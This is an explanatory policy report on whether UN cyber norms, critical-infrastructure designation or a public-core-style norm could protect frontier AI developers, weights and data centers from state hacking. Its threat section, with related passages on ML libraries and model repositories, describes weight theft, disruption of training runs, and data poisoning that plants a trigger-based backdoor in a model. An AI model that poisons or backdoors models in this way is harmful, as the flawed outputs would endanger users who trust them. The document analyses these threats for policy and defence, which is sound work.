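# Proposals to Protect Frontier AI Developers, Model Weights and Data Centers from State Cyber Operations

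## What would be protected and which rules already apply

Proposals to protect frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers from state cyber operations call for a rule of conduct between governments. States would agree not to use hacking to sabotage the companies, models and data centers behind the most capable AI systems, or to corrupt the models that civilians use. A frontier AI developer is a company or state body that trains models at or near the highest current capability.

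No agreed text of such a rule exists. The closest proposal from a government at the United Nations is a single line from South Africa, which in 2024 asked for a norm against "AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems". *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026), Kastelic's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), records the request. Lawyers, strategists and specialists in infrastructure policy have proposed other versions, some of which would extend existing protections for power grids or the core of the internet to AI. Some strategists oppose the whole idea because they think the threat of sabotage deters a reckless race for dominance.

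### The assets

Developers train a frontier model on a cluster of tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, housed in one or several data centers and working on a single computation for weeks or months. The chips exchange results constantly, so a fault in the network, cooling or power supply can stall the whole run. Engineers save the state of the run at intervals, so a brief stoppage sets it back only by the work done since the last save and the time it takes to find the fault. If chips or power equipment are wrecked, however, replacements can take months to arrive.

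A training run produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The weights are also small compared with the hardware used to train them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours.

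Developers run finished models for users, a process called inference, on fleets of servers spread over many sites, with copies of the weights at each. If one site fails, the others can take over some of its traffic, but having more sites also gives a thief more places to try to steal the weights. Developers often rent these servers from cloud companies that also serve banks, hospitals and government offices, so an attack on an inference fleet can hurt people who have never used the model.

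Training data is harder to protect. Developers gather text, images and code from the public web, license more from publishers, and pay people to write examples or grade answers. Much of this material originates outside the developer's network, where an attacker can tamper with it without breaking into the developer's systems.

People with access can also be targets, including researchers who can read the weights, administrators who control accounts, and technicians and contractors who can walk up to the machines. An intelligence service can trick them into giving up a password, or bribe or threaten them. An engineer who takes a bribe and carries a drive out of the building has not carried out a cyber operation in the usual sense, so a rule limited to cyber operations would not cover the theft.

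### Four things a state might do

*Exfiltration* means copying data or weights out of a network without permission. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password might send a weight file abroad in small pieces over several nights. The developer would still have its model and its service would keep running, but it would no longer have exclusive control of the model.

*Disruption* stops or degrades equipment. For example, attackers who gain access to a data center's cooling controls could halt a training run by letting the chips overheat.

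*Poisoning* corrupts training data so that the model learns errors or hidden behavior. Suppose an agency plants thousands of web pages of sample code, all with the same subtle security flaw wherever one software library appears. A model trained on those pages may write vulnerable programs for every user who mentions the library and behave normally for everyone else. Hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present is called a backdoor. The developer may not notice it for months, and the harm falls mostly on users.

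*Pre-positioning* means gaining and keeping access to a network to be able to disrupt it later. An intelligence service might install a remote-access program in the power management system of a training site and leave it dormant for two years.

Disruption and poisoning are both sabotage, meaning operations intended to damage or degrade rather than copy. In practice, operations in the different categories begin with the same steps, so a defender who finds an unknown program on an administrator's machine usually cannot tell whether its owner wanted to read files, steal the weights or shut the site down in a crisis.

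### The UN cyber norms

Governments already have shared expectations about hacking one another. Between July 2014 and June 2015, a UN group of governmental experts drew up eleven norms for how states use information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers and networks. The General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and, as Kastelic recounts, called on member states to be guided by it. All UN members have since reaffirmed the norms, and a later expert group added an explanation of each one in 2021. The norms are identified by their letters in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report. Five are directly relevant to AI developers and are paraphrased here from Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, a reference page on digital diplomacy.

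| Norm | What a state should do |
|---|---|
| 13(c) | Not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts by means of ICTs |
| 13(f) | Not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or otherwise impairs the use and operation of that infrastructure to serve the public |
| 13(g) | Take appropriate measures to protect its own critical infrastructure from ICT threats |
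| 13(h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious ICT attack, and to requests to curb such activity coming from its own territory |
| 13(i) | Take reasonable steps to keep the ICT supply chain sound, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and the use of harmful hidden functions |

Norm 13(f) comes closest to banning sabotage of AI developers, but it protects a developer only if several conditions hold. One is that the target must be critical infrastructure, meaning facilities and services that a state has designated as essential to its society. There is no common UN list, so each state decides for itself. Kastelic reports that delegations at the UN talks of 2021 to 2025 argued for different sectors: health, elections, civil aviation and the technical core of the internet. National governments would have to decide whether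 AI developers belong on their lists before diplomats take up the question.

The attacker must also be breaching an obligation under international law, so Norm 13(f) restates existing duties for one class of target and adds no new prohibition. The operation must also intentionally damage the infrastructure or impair its service to the public. An attack on an inference fleet that answers questions for hospitals and schools could meet either condition. A training cluster halfway through a run does not yet serve the public, so a state complaining of an attack on it would have to show intentional damage. A forced pause that leaves every chip intact might not count as damage.

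The plain wording of 13(f) does not cover theft of weights, since copying a file neither damages it nor interrupts anyone's service. Digital Watch describes the norms as covering cyber espionage, but none of the eleven texts on its page mentions spying. In a December 2021 position paper, China proposed that states oppose activities that "impair or steal important data of other States' critical infrastructure", but that proposal, like every other new norm put forward in those years, failed to win consensus. Dormant access is in much the same position as theft, because it damages nothing until someone uses it.

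Poisoning fits better under 13(i), because a backdoor in a model is a harmful hidden function in the ordinary sense of the words, and a developer's training data is part of its product's supply chain. This reading rests on the wording, and states have not agreed to it. In Kastelic's account, the measures that delegations discussed under 13(i) between 2021 and 2025 were inventories of software components, certification schemes, security labels for connected household devices and curbs on the trade in commercial hacking tools. The commitment is also weaker, since states should "seek to prevent" hidden functions under 13(i), whereas under 13(f) they should not engage in the conduct it describes.

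The norms on territory and assistance matter because attackers rarely connect directly from their own country. If they attack a developer through rented servers in a third country, the victim's government can ask that country to shut the servers down under norm 13(h), but only if the developer counts as critical infrastructure. Norm 13(c) does not depend on that designation, but it applies only to "internationally wrongful acts", so it covers weight theft only if the theft breaks international law. States also disagree about whether 13(c) is binding. The Netherlands and Iran regard the underlying duty of diligence as binding law, while Israel and Portugal treat it as a voluntary expectation.

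Norm 13(g) points inward. A government that hosts frontier developers can act on it at once, without waiting for a rival's restraint.

Norm 13(k), which is not in the table, shows that states can agree to protect a named class of organization. It says that states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorized computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents. This protection does not depend on the teams being critical infrastructure or on the harm separately breaching international law. In return, a state should not use its own response teams for malicious activity abroad. An equivalent norm for AI developers would be simple to draft, but the matching restriction would be awkward because those developers would have to stay out of offensive operations.

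All eleven norms are voluntary, so ignoring one does not in itself break the law, although the same act may breach a treaty or customary rule. Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua have argued that this makes the norms ineffective, and Russia added that a voluntary system favors the states with the strongest cyber capabilities. Canada, Germany, Poland and the United States, among others, replied that the problem is poor compliance with existing rules, which a new treaty would not fix. Their reply also counts against a new voluntary norm for AI. If governments already disregard 13(f) when the target is a power grid, adding a sentence about data centers might not change their behavior.

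### From the 2025 report to the Global Mechanism

The working group that received South Africa's proposal met from 2021 to 2025 and was open to every UN member. Delegations spoke more than 800 times on norms alone, by Kastelic's count, and spent much of that time debating whether to write new norms or carry out existing ones. The chair invited specific proposals in February 2024. Bangladesh proposed that states ensure that AI built into ICT systems on their territory is transparent, accountable and unbiased. That proposal concerns how AI behaves and would not protect a developer under attack. South Africa's proposal does concern attacks, but the one line on record does not specify what counts as an AI system, whether theft is an attack, or whether states would be promising restraint or only better defenses.

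The group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), states noted in the report that AI and quantum computing are widening opportunities for development, and that AI systems and the data used to train them need to be safe and secure. Governments from every bloc accepted that models and training data need securing, but they did not commit to refrain from cyber operations against those of other states. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly endorsed the report by adopting its resolution *Open-ended Working Group* (2025) without a vote.

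The report also created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, describes its five-year cycle as four years of formal plenaries and informal thematic groups, followed by a review conference in the fifth. At the opening session in March 2026, the delegations that spoke leaned toward carrying out existing commitments rather than negotiating new ones, according to Digital Watch's machine-generated summary, *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

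At the first substantive plenary, held from 20 to 24 July 2026, delegations debating threats talked about AI chiefly as a weapon. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that staff prepared with AI tools, lists the worries of France, Japan, Brazil and others: faster discovery of software flaws, convincing fraud at scale, and attackers needing less skill. Several delegations also described the disruption of data centers, undersea cables and satellites as a strategic risk.

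Iran went further and described AI facilities as targets. Its delegate accused the United States and Israel of coordinated cyber and physical attacks in February 2026 on telecommunications sites, data centers and "artificial intelligence infrastructure", according to the automatic and unofficial transcript in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). He said there were more than 100 cyberattacks a day. He named no facility and offered no evidence, so this is an allegation by one party to a conflict. It is still a sign that attacks on AI infrastructure have become a grievance raised at the UN and are no longer only a scenario in strategy papers.

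The same plenary offered little hope of a quick agreement. *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in Action"), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a split between Russia and its partners, who want new rules to be legally binding, and most Western states, led by the United States, who want them to be voluntary. China's delegate accused an unnamed country, plainly the United States, of building AI into its offensive cyber strategy and enlisting large technology companies in military operations. He also objected that Western governments discuss the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models in a closed circle. Russia asked for a debate on the "militarization of the private sector", by which it meant technology companies that sell worldwide as neutral suppliers while working for their home country's armed forces and intelligence services. A norm protecting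 American AI companies would achieve little unless Russia and China observed it, and both governments were describing such companies as part of the American military effort.

Other states wanted a narrower agenda. New Zealand asked the Mechanism to leave AI governance to the UN bodies already working on it and limit itself to the effects of AI on cybersecurity. According to the UN transcript of the session on organization, Kiribati said that states should "consolidate before we expand" and put the eleven norms into practice first. China insisted in the same session that topics for the thematic groups need consensus, or else every country should be free to raise its own.

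AI infrastructure could next come up in those groups. Australia and Egypt will co-facilitate one, on emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands will guide the other, on basic capacities for protecting such infrastructure. Neither had met as of 4 December 2026, and UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists their first meetings for 7 to 11 December. Those meetings are unlikely to produce a draft norm on AI developers, because the groups are informal and several delegations were still asking in July how the groups' recommendations would reach the plenary.

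### Peacetime and wartime law

Binding international law applies alongside the voluntary norms, and its rules for a given act of sabotage depend on whether the states concerned are in an armed conflict.

Outside armed conflict, the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and customary law forbids them to coerce another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Many governments also hold that a cyber intrusion can by itself violate sovereignty, but others disagree. A state injured by a breach of these rules may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop. If one government overheats a training cluster in another country in peacetime, the legal question is which of these rules it broke. A foreign state may not damage the cluster just because the company that owns it has military customers.

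Once states use armed force against each other, the law of armed conflict also applies, whether or not anyone has declared war. It permits much that peacetime law forbids, including the destruction of military objectives. A military objective is roughly an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. A belligerent may not attack civilian objects, and it must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage it expects. To classify the cluster, lawyers would ask what work it was doing and for whom. The Charter still governs the separate question of whether a state was entitled to resort to force at all.

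The point at which one body of law gives way to the other is unsettled for cyber operations. Most lawyers accept that a cyber operation could start an armed conflict if its effects were like those of a bombing. They disagree about operations that only erase data or interrupt a service, which include much of the plausible sabotage against AI developers.

The distinction also limits norm 13(f), which applies only when the attacker is breaching international law. If a state was entitled to resort to force, and its attack on a military objective respects the law of armed conflict, the norm does not forbid the attack, even if the target is listed as critical infrastructure. If the resort to force was unlawful, the same attack still breaches the Charter, and 13(f) can apply to it. Iran called the attacks of February 2026 part of an unlawful military aggression. If Iran is right, an attack on an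 Iranian data center would breach the Charter whatever the center was doing. If the campaign was lawful, the legality of the attack would depend on what the center did for Iran's armed forces and on the harm to civilians that the attackers had reason to expect. In both cases, binding law would determine whether the attack was legal, and the norm would add no prohibition of its own.

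## Protecting AI developers as critical infrastructure

Norm 13(f) may add no new prohibition, but every UN member has endorsed it, and each state decides what belongs on its list of critical infrastructure. A government that wants other states to leave its AI developers alone could therefore add the developers to its list instead of negotiating a new norm.

### The case for designation

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital" to the country that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Supporters of designating AI as critical infrastructure think the country already depends on it that much. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, counts more than 440 public-sector uses of AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or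 national security. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov add in *The Invisible Backbone* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, August 2026) that a handful of companies build the models on which other products run. If one of those models were compromised, banks, utilities and government offices could all be exposed to the same flaw at once.

However, wide use does not prove dependence. Kelly and Maksimov themselves cite a 2025 MIT study in which 60 percent of the organizations surveyed had evaluated AI tools built for businesses, but only five percent had put one into production. Adoption has grown since then, but a hospital that can manage for a day without its AI tool does not yet depend on it as it depends on electricity.

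If the dependence is real, the government can designate the sector as critical infrastructure without other countries' agreement. In the United States, the president can do this by memorandum. Norm 13(f) then applies to an AI data center as it does to a power station. If another state sabotages the data center, the host government can cite a commitment the attacker has already endorsed. It can also ask third countries for help under norm 13(h).

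This route is also fast because it avoids the dispute over new rules at the UN's Global Mechanism. Even if foreign governments ignore the norm, the developer still benefits domestically from a lead agency, threat intelligence and help after an attack.

Both American reports argue for designation only on the domestic ground that it would let the government defend AI infrastructure better. The link to norm 13(f) is an inference from the norm's wording.

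### What the American proposals would cover

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would cover model development, including the weights and the software that developers use to evaluate models. It would also cover computing facilities and their hardware, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Power lines and fiber would stay in their own sectors unless they specifically serve AI computing, as a fiber link between two AI data centers does.

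The American Security Project makes a narrower proposal, that AI data centers become the 17th US critical infrastructure sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The president would amend National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), the April 2024 document that lists the current 16. To limit the sector to the largest sites, the think tank borrows a threshold from Executive Order 14318, a July 2025 order on data center permits. That order covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training or inference.

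| Asset | Americans for Responsible Innovation | American Security Project |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, weights and evaluation software | Covered | Not covered in their own right |
| Data centers | All that specialize in AI | Only those above the size threshold |
| Chip designers and factories | Covered | Not covered |
| Platforms that deliver models | Covered | Only the large data centers they run on |
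| Power, water and fiber | Covered where they serve AI computing specifically | Remain in their own sectors, with a new body to coordinate |

CISA uses a four-part test to decide whether a group of assets should be a new sector. The assets must perform common functions, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must be inadequate to manage the risk, and the sector must be likely to benefit from coordinating with the government. Space systems and the bioeconomy (industries built on biological materials and processes) were candidates, but President Biden left them out of NSM-22. Senior officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough.

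Kelly and Maksimov think AI meets the test for designation that space and the bioeconomy failed. They argue that federal agencies already regulate space systems, while no agency has comparable authority over AI, and that few other industries have to worry about poisoned training data or stolen weights. This distinguishes AI well from the bioeconomy but less well from space. AI also spans many sectors, and the case for designating it rests on that fact.

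Matt Hayden, a former Department of Homeland Security official who worked on infrastructure risk, expects at least frontier models to be designated as critical infrastructure one day, under a new sector or an existing one. He told CyberScoop in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that he also expects agencies to fight over which of them would lead. Maksimov favors CISA because it already manages eight sectors, but the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy under the Trump administration.

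### Where the law stands

The United States had not yet designated AI as critical infrastructure when SC Media published *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary on the August report. The status of data centers is less clear. Lee (2025) writes in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that NSM-22 designated them as a critical part of US infrastructure. The American Security Project sees a gap, because data centers have no sector of their own and fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. An existing sector may be enough for norm 13(f), since the norm's wording does not require a separate one. The US government could already tell other governments that it regards its large AI data centers as part of the information technology sector.

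President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 addresses AI and cybersecurity but does not designate AI developers or data centers as critical infrastructure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), treats frontier models mainly as tools for defending other systems. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

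The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing requirement.

The order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But in setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws, it lists "the AI industry" and "operators of critical infrastructure" as separate partners. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, makes the same distinction. A foreign government could reasonably cite that wording as a sign that the US government does not yet regard AI developers as critical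 infrastructure.

AI developers are starting to get some of the practical help that comes with critical infrastructure status without having the status itself. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. In July the Department of Homeland Security introduced a program called ANCHOR-CI. Hayden told CyberScoop that the program allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors, so a frontier developer might gain critical infrastructure status without a new presidential memorandum.

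Britain has gone further on data centers, declaring them critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy and water. As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill set out legal duties for data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. A frontier training cluster would easily exceed both thresholds.

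The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 lists cloud and data center providers among its sectors of high criticality and requires them to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. But its preamble excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own data center could therefore fall outside the category, while one that rents the same chips from a cloud provider uses a covered facility. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep the models and their physical infrastructure adequately secure, but it does not make those developers critical infrastructure.

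China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016, as Lee notes, required data centers to guard against domestic and foreign threats. The law also created a category called critical information infrastructure, which covers fields such as telecommunications, energy and finance, and any other system whose destruction would seriously endanger national security or public welfare. Under regulations from 2021, the authorities for each sector identify the operators and notify them and the Ministry of Public Security, but need not publish a list. A large AI data center could qualify under the law's open-ended provision, and a foreign government would have no reliable way to find out whether it had been designated.

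### Objections and replies

An American memorandum binds American agencies but imposes no duty on Russia or China, and neither government agreed that whatever companies the United States names would be off limits. Supporters can reply that designation does not have to create a duty, because governments accepted the commitment not to damage critical infrastructure when they endorsed the UN norms, knowing that each state would draw up its own list. They can add that a government that dismisses the American list can hardly expect others to respect its own.

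The reply settles whether a data center can count as critical infrastructure, but norm 13(f) covers only operations that already breach international law. A state that believes a two-day shutdown breaks no rule could accept the whole American list and still deny violating the norm. Designation mostly gives notice, so that an attacker can no longer claim not to have known how the host government regarded the target, and a secret list like China's gives no such notice.

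Norm 13(f) also refers to infrastructure that serves the public, and a developer's internal research may serve nobody outside the company for months. Supporters have a better answer to this objection, since governments already designate industries that most people never deal with directly. The US list includes critical manufacturing, which covers makers of turbines and transformers. Intentionally damaging a facility may also be enough to violate the norm, even if the facility has no customers.

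The breadth of the proposals is harder to defend. If a country designates everything from chip factories to chatbots as critical infrastructure, other governments may decide that the label means little and stop treating it as a reason for restraint, even when the target is a hospital or a power station. The United States already has trouble with its current sectors. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that the 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, wants to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

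Both American proposals include ways to narrow the list. The American Security Project would use its size threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government identify the sector's most important companies and give them priority. It would also have CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology classify AI systems by capability, intended use and possible effect on health and safety. A short list would support the norm better than a list covering the whole sector, because other governments could see what they were supposed to avoid.

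Publishing a short list would also reveal to attackers which sites matter most. This would do little harm for the largest AI data centers, which are impossible to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports researchers' estimates that the Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 751 megawatts and the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, about 295. Publication would do more harm if it identified a modest building that runs a service many hospitals rely on.

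### A training cluster and an inference fleet

Suppose a developer is seven weeks into a ten-week training run on 100,000 chips at a single campus. Nobody outside the company uses the site. A foreign agency breaks into the cooling controls and forces the operators to shut everything down for two days. The engineers save their work every hour, so they lose at most an hour of progress. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the idle time costs $9.6 million, and the model arrives two days late.

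The host government has a weak complaint under norm 13(f), even if it has designated the campus as critical infrastructure, because no public service stopped and no equipment broke.

The agency might instead destroy the transformers that supply the campus. Kelly and Maksimov point out that large transformers can take months or even years to replace. Destroying them would be intentional damage in the ordinary sense, and it would also be easier to call unlawful. Designation could be decisive here, because without it the norm might not apply to the campus.

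The same company runs its finished models for customers from six sites of equal capacity, each normally 75 percent used. Hospitals use the service to flag urgent scans, and banks use it to screen payments for fraud. If the agency shuts down one site, the other five can take over its work by running at 90 percent. If it shuts down two, one request in nine fails even with the remaining four at full capacity. An attack on software that all six sites share, such as the system that checks customers' accounts, could stop the whole service.

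Patients whose urgent scans go unflagged may wait longer for treatment, and banks must either hold payments or let them through unscreened. Norm 13(f) fits this case much better, because the attack has interrupted a service to the public even though every chip still works. The host government would still have to show that the attack breached international law, but harm to hospitals makes that easier to argue.

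Health care and financial services are already critical infrastructure in the United States, so an attack on the fleet that disables hospitals could fall under norm 13(f) even if the AI company has no special status. The attacker might argue that it meant to hurt the company and that the harm to hospitals was incidental. Designating the fleet itself as critical infrastructure would weaken that defense.

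For the purposes of norm 13(f), the American Security Project's size threshold would often protect the wrong site. For example, a training campus that draws 150 megawatts would qualify, but a fleet of 60-megawatt inference sites that serves hospitals would not. Americans for Responsible Innovation's definition covers both. A test based on who depends on a facility would work better than one based on its electricity use.

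Even that test would be hard to apply, because developers can switch many chips between training and inference. A company could send a small share of public traffic through its training campus and claim that the whole site serves the public. Governments would have to decide how much public use is enough, and neither American proposal sets a figure.

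## Extending the norm on the public core of the internet to shared AI infrastructure

Another approach protects systems that all countries share, whoever owns them, instead of the systems each government designates. It is modeled on a proposed norm on the public core of the internet, the shared technical systems on which the internet's general availability and integrity depend. Under an AI version, states would be expected not to damage software and models that people use worldwide.

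### Where the norm came from

Dennis Broeders developed the idea at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent body that advises the Dutch government. In *The public core of the internet*, Broeders (2015) described the internet's main protocols and infrastructure as a global public good that benefits everyone as long as no one corrupts it. He worried about growing interference by governments. Intelligence agencies were building backdoors into commercial products, and censors were using the internet's naming system to block websites. Each government pursued its own goal and made the network less reliable for users everywhere. Broeders wanted states to treat the protocols as a neutral zone in which they would not interfere.

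The Dutch government adopted the idea in its 2017 cyber strategy. It also proposed a norm to the UN expert group that met in 2016 and 2017, but the group could not agree on a report. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), which began work in February 2017, also took up the idea. Its 28 members came from 16 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and included former officials, internet engineers and human rights specialists. The GCSC was a civil society initiative, however, and could not commit any government.

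The norm first appeared in the GCSC's *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017). The GCSC's final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), contains a slightly shorter version.

### What the norm forbids

Under the norm, states and private actors should not carry out, or knowingly permit, operations that deliberately do substantial damage to the core's "general availability or integrity". Accidental damage does not violate the norm, and neither does a narrow operation, because the GCSC interprets "general availability" as requiring a substantial impact on the general population. An agency could divert one foreign ministry's traffic without violating the norm, but making most of a country's websites unreachable would violate it.

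The norm does not mention confidentiality, although Broeders listed it in 2015 among the aims the internet should serve. Copying data from the core therefore does not violate the norm unless the intruder also damages something. An AI version with the same wording would not cover the theft of model weights.

CircleID (2019), a website on internet infrastructure, presented the norm as a more specific form of norm 13(f), the UN norm on critical infrastructure. The public core norm has two advantages over 13(f). It covers targets that no government has designated as critical, and it covers attacks that do not breach international law. The second advantage might not survive adoption by the UN. In a March 2021 working group report, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, states said that norms do not seek to prohibit action otherwise consistent with international law.

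### What counts as the core

To decide what to protect, the GCSC asked experts in communications infrastructure and cyber defense to score types of infrastructure from zero (unworthy of special protection) to ten (essential). Every category scored between 6.02 and 9.01. The GCSC's *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018) then named four groups:

- the systems that route data between networks;
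- the systems that assign names and numbers to sites and machines;
- the cryptographic systems that prove identity and secure transactions;
- the physical cables that carry traffic for regions or populations.

The final report in 2019 added software and data centers. The software entry covers the source code, development processes and update systems of software used in the internet's core "and by large portions of the Internet-using public". It is unclear whether software must meet both conditions or only one. The data center entry covers buildings that house servers and content, and the systems that keep them running.

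These two entries offer the easiest way to bring AI under the norm, but their standing is uncertain. The GCSC's *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference* (2021) again includes only the four groups from 2018 in the core. Both definitions allow for later additions, but the GCSC will not make them. Its secretariat closed after a last series of papers in December 2021, according to *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*, a page by HCSS, the Dutch think tank that hosted it. Governments or a new group of experts would have to broaden the list.

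### How far governments took it up

The norm's wording spread quickly. The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a French-led declaration of 2018, includes a promise to protect the public core. Governments, companies and civil society groups can sign it, but signing creates no legal obligation.

The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) put the phrase into binding law, but it does not forbid governments to attack the core. It requires ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to help member states and EU institutions develop policies that sustain the "general availability or integrity of the public core of the open internet". The GCSC welcomed the Act's preamble, which calls the core a global public good. The European Commission's proposed replacement, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), would repeal the 2019 Act, so ENISA would keep this task only if the final text includes it.

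At the UN, 18 of the 49 state comments on an early draft of the working group's 2021 report referred to the public core directly or indirectly. The final report includes the phrase "endeavouring to ensure the general availability and integrity of the Internet". The GCSC counts this report and the UN expert group's report of the same year as endorsing the main parts of its norm. But it notes that both reports apply the words "availability and integrity" to critical information infrastructure, whereas its own norm applies them to the public core. UN members accepted the aim but did not create a separate protected class, which an AI version would need.

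### Three tests for shared infrastructure

Neither Broeders nor the GCSC published formal criteria for the core, but their reasons for including routing and naming systems suggest three.

Broeders explained in the Observer Research Foundation's *Defining the protection of ‘the public core of the internet’* (2017) that every country's digital economy, society and government depends on the public core of the internet. He kept his definition close to the minimum that the internet needs to function, because he expected a shorter list of systems to win more support.

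They also have no substitute. Networks use a common protocol to exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and computers look up website names in a directory system with a single root. A country could set up its own root, but the same name might then lead its users to one site and foreign users to another.

Finally, damage to the core spreads to all states, including the attacker. Broeders observed that if the United States turned off the root servers on its territory, the harm would reach far beyond its borders. He compared the core to the Rhine, which runs through several sovereign states that have accepted limits on what they may do to it. His case is stronger than the comparison suggests, because an upstream country can escape its own pollution, but a state that corrupts a shared protocol must use it too.

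This self-interest has limits, because shared dependence does not restrain an attacker who expects the damage to fall on someone else. The GCSC traced most past interference with the core to groups backed by or affiliated with states, and only one case, the 2016 attack on the domain name company Dyn, probably to criminals. Its examples of interference include the 2011 compromise of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity.

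The GCSC's own list is also looser than the three tests. For instance, it includes password managers, although a user who loses one can switch to another. An AI system that fails a test could still be included on such a list, but attackers would have less self-interest in sparing it.

### Applying the tests to AI

The GCSC's definitions do not mention any AI system, so the case for including one rests on the norm's text and the reasoning behind it.

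| Candidate | Does everyone depend on it? | Is it hard to replace? | Would damage reach the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning libraries | Most AI developers do, and the public does indirectly | Yes, for existing programs | Yes, if the code is corrupt |
| Model repositories | Many developers do | Partly | Yes, if files are corrupt; less so in an outage |
| Widely used open-weight models | Not on any single model | No | Only if the original release is corrupt |
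| Large cloud inference services | Many countries do | Yes, in the short term | Often not |
| Proprietary frontier models | No | No, for most uses | Often not |

**Machine-learning libraries**, which are packages of ready-made code for building and running models, come closest to passing all three tests. The best known are PyTorch and TensorFlow. American and Chinese developers both use PyTorch. A company starting a new project could choose another library, but rewriting a large existing system might take months.

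If an intelligence agency slips a flaw into an official update of such a library, developers around the world will install the update, including those in the agency's own country. A warning broad enough to protect the country's whole economy would probably reveal the operation. Other libraries don't help, because developers don't know they have a reason to switch.

An outage is much less serious, because developers can keep using the copies they already have if attackers take the download server offline. Libraries therefore pass the tests when the threat is corruption, but not when it is a loss of availability.

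**Model repositories** are websites, most prominently Hugging Face, where developers publish models for others to download. A three-day outage would stop a software vendor whose servers download a model from the site every time they start, but a vendor that keeps its own copy might not notice. Other repositories can carry the same files, so no repository is as hard to replace as the root of the domain name system.

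The risk of corrupted files is again a stronger argument for protection than the risk of downtime. If an intruder replaced a popular model file on the site, the replacement could reach users in dozens of countries before anyone compared it with the original. A repository is similar in this way to the update systems in the GCSC's software entry. It narrowly qualifies for protection as a channel for distributing files, but not as a service that must always be online.

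Attackers can hardly make **open-weight models** unavailable, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Mark Datysgeld pointed out in a February 2026 comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that existing weights sit on hard drives around the world. Users who distrust one model can also switch to another, so no single model is indispensable.

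*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, calls for treating open models as global public goods, the term Broeders used for the public core. Stauffacher's example is Apertus, a Swiss model with public weights, data and training methods. But he wants development banks to fund such models so that poorer countries have access to AI, and he does not propose a ban on attacking them. A model can benefit the whole world without the world depending on it. Individual open-weight models fail the tests, although corrupting a popular one before its release would affect every copy and every product built on it.

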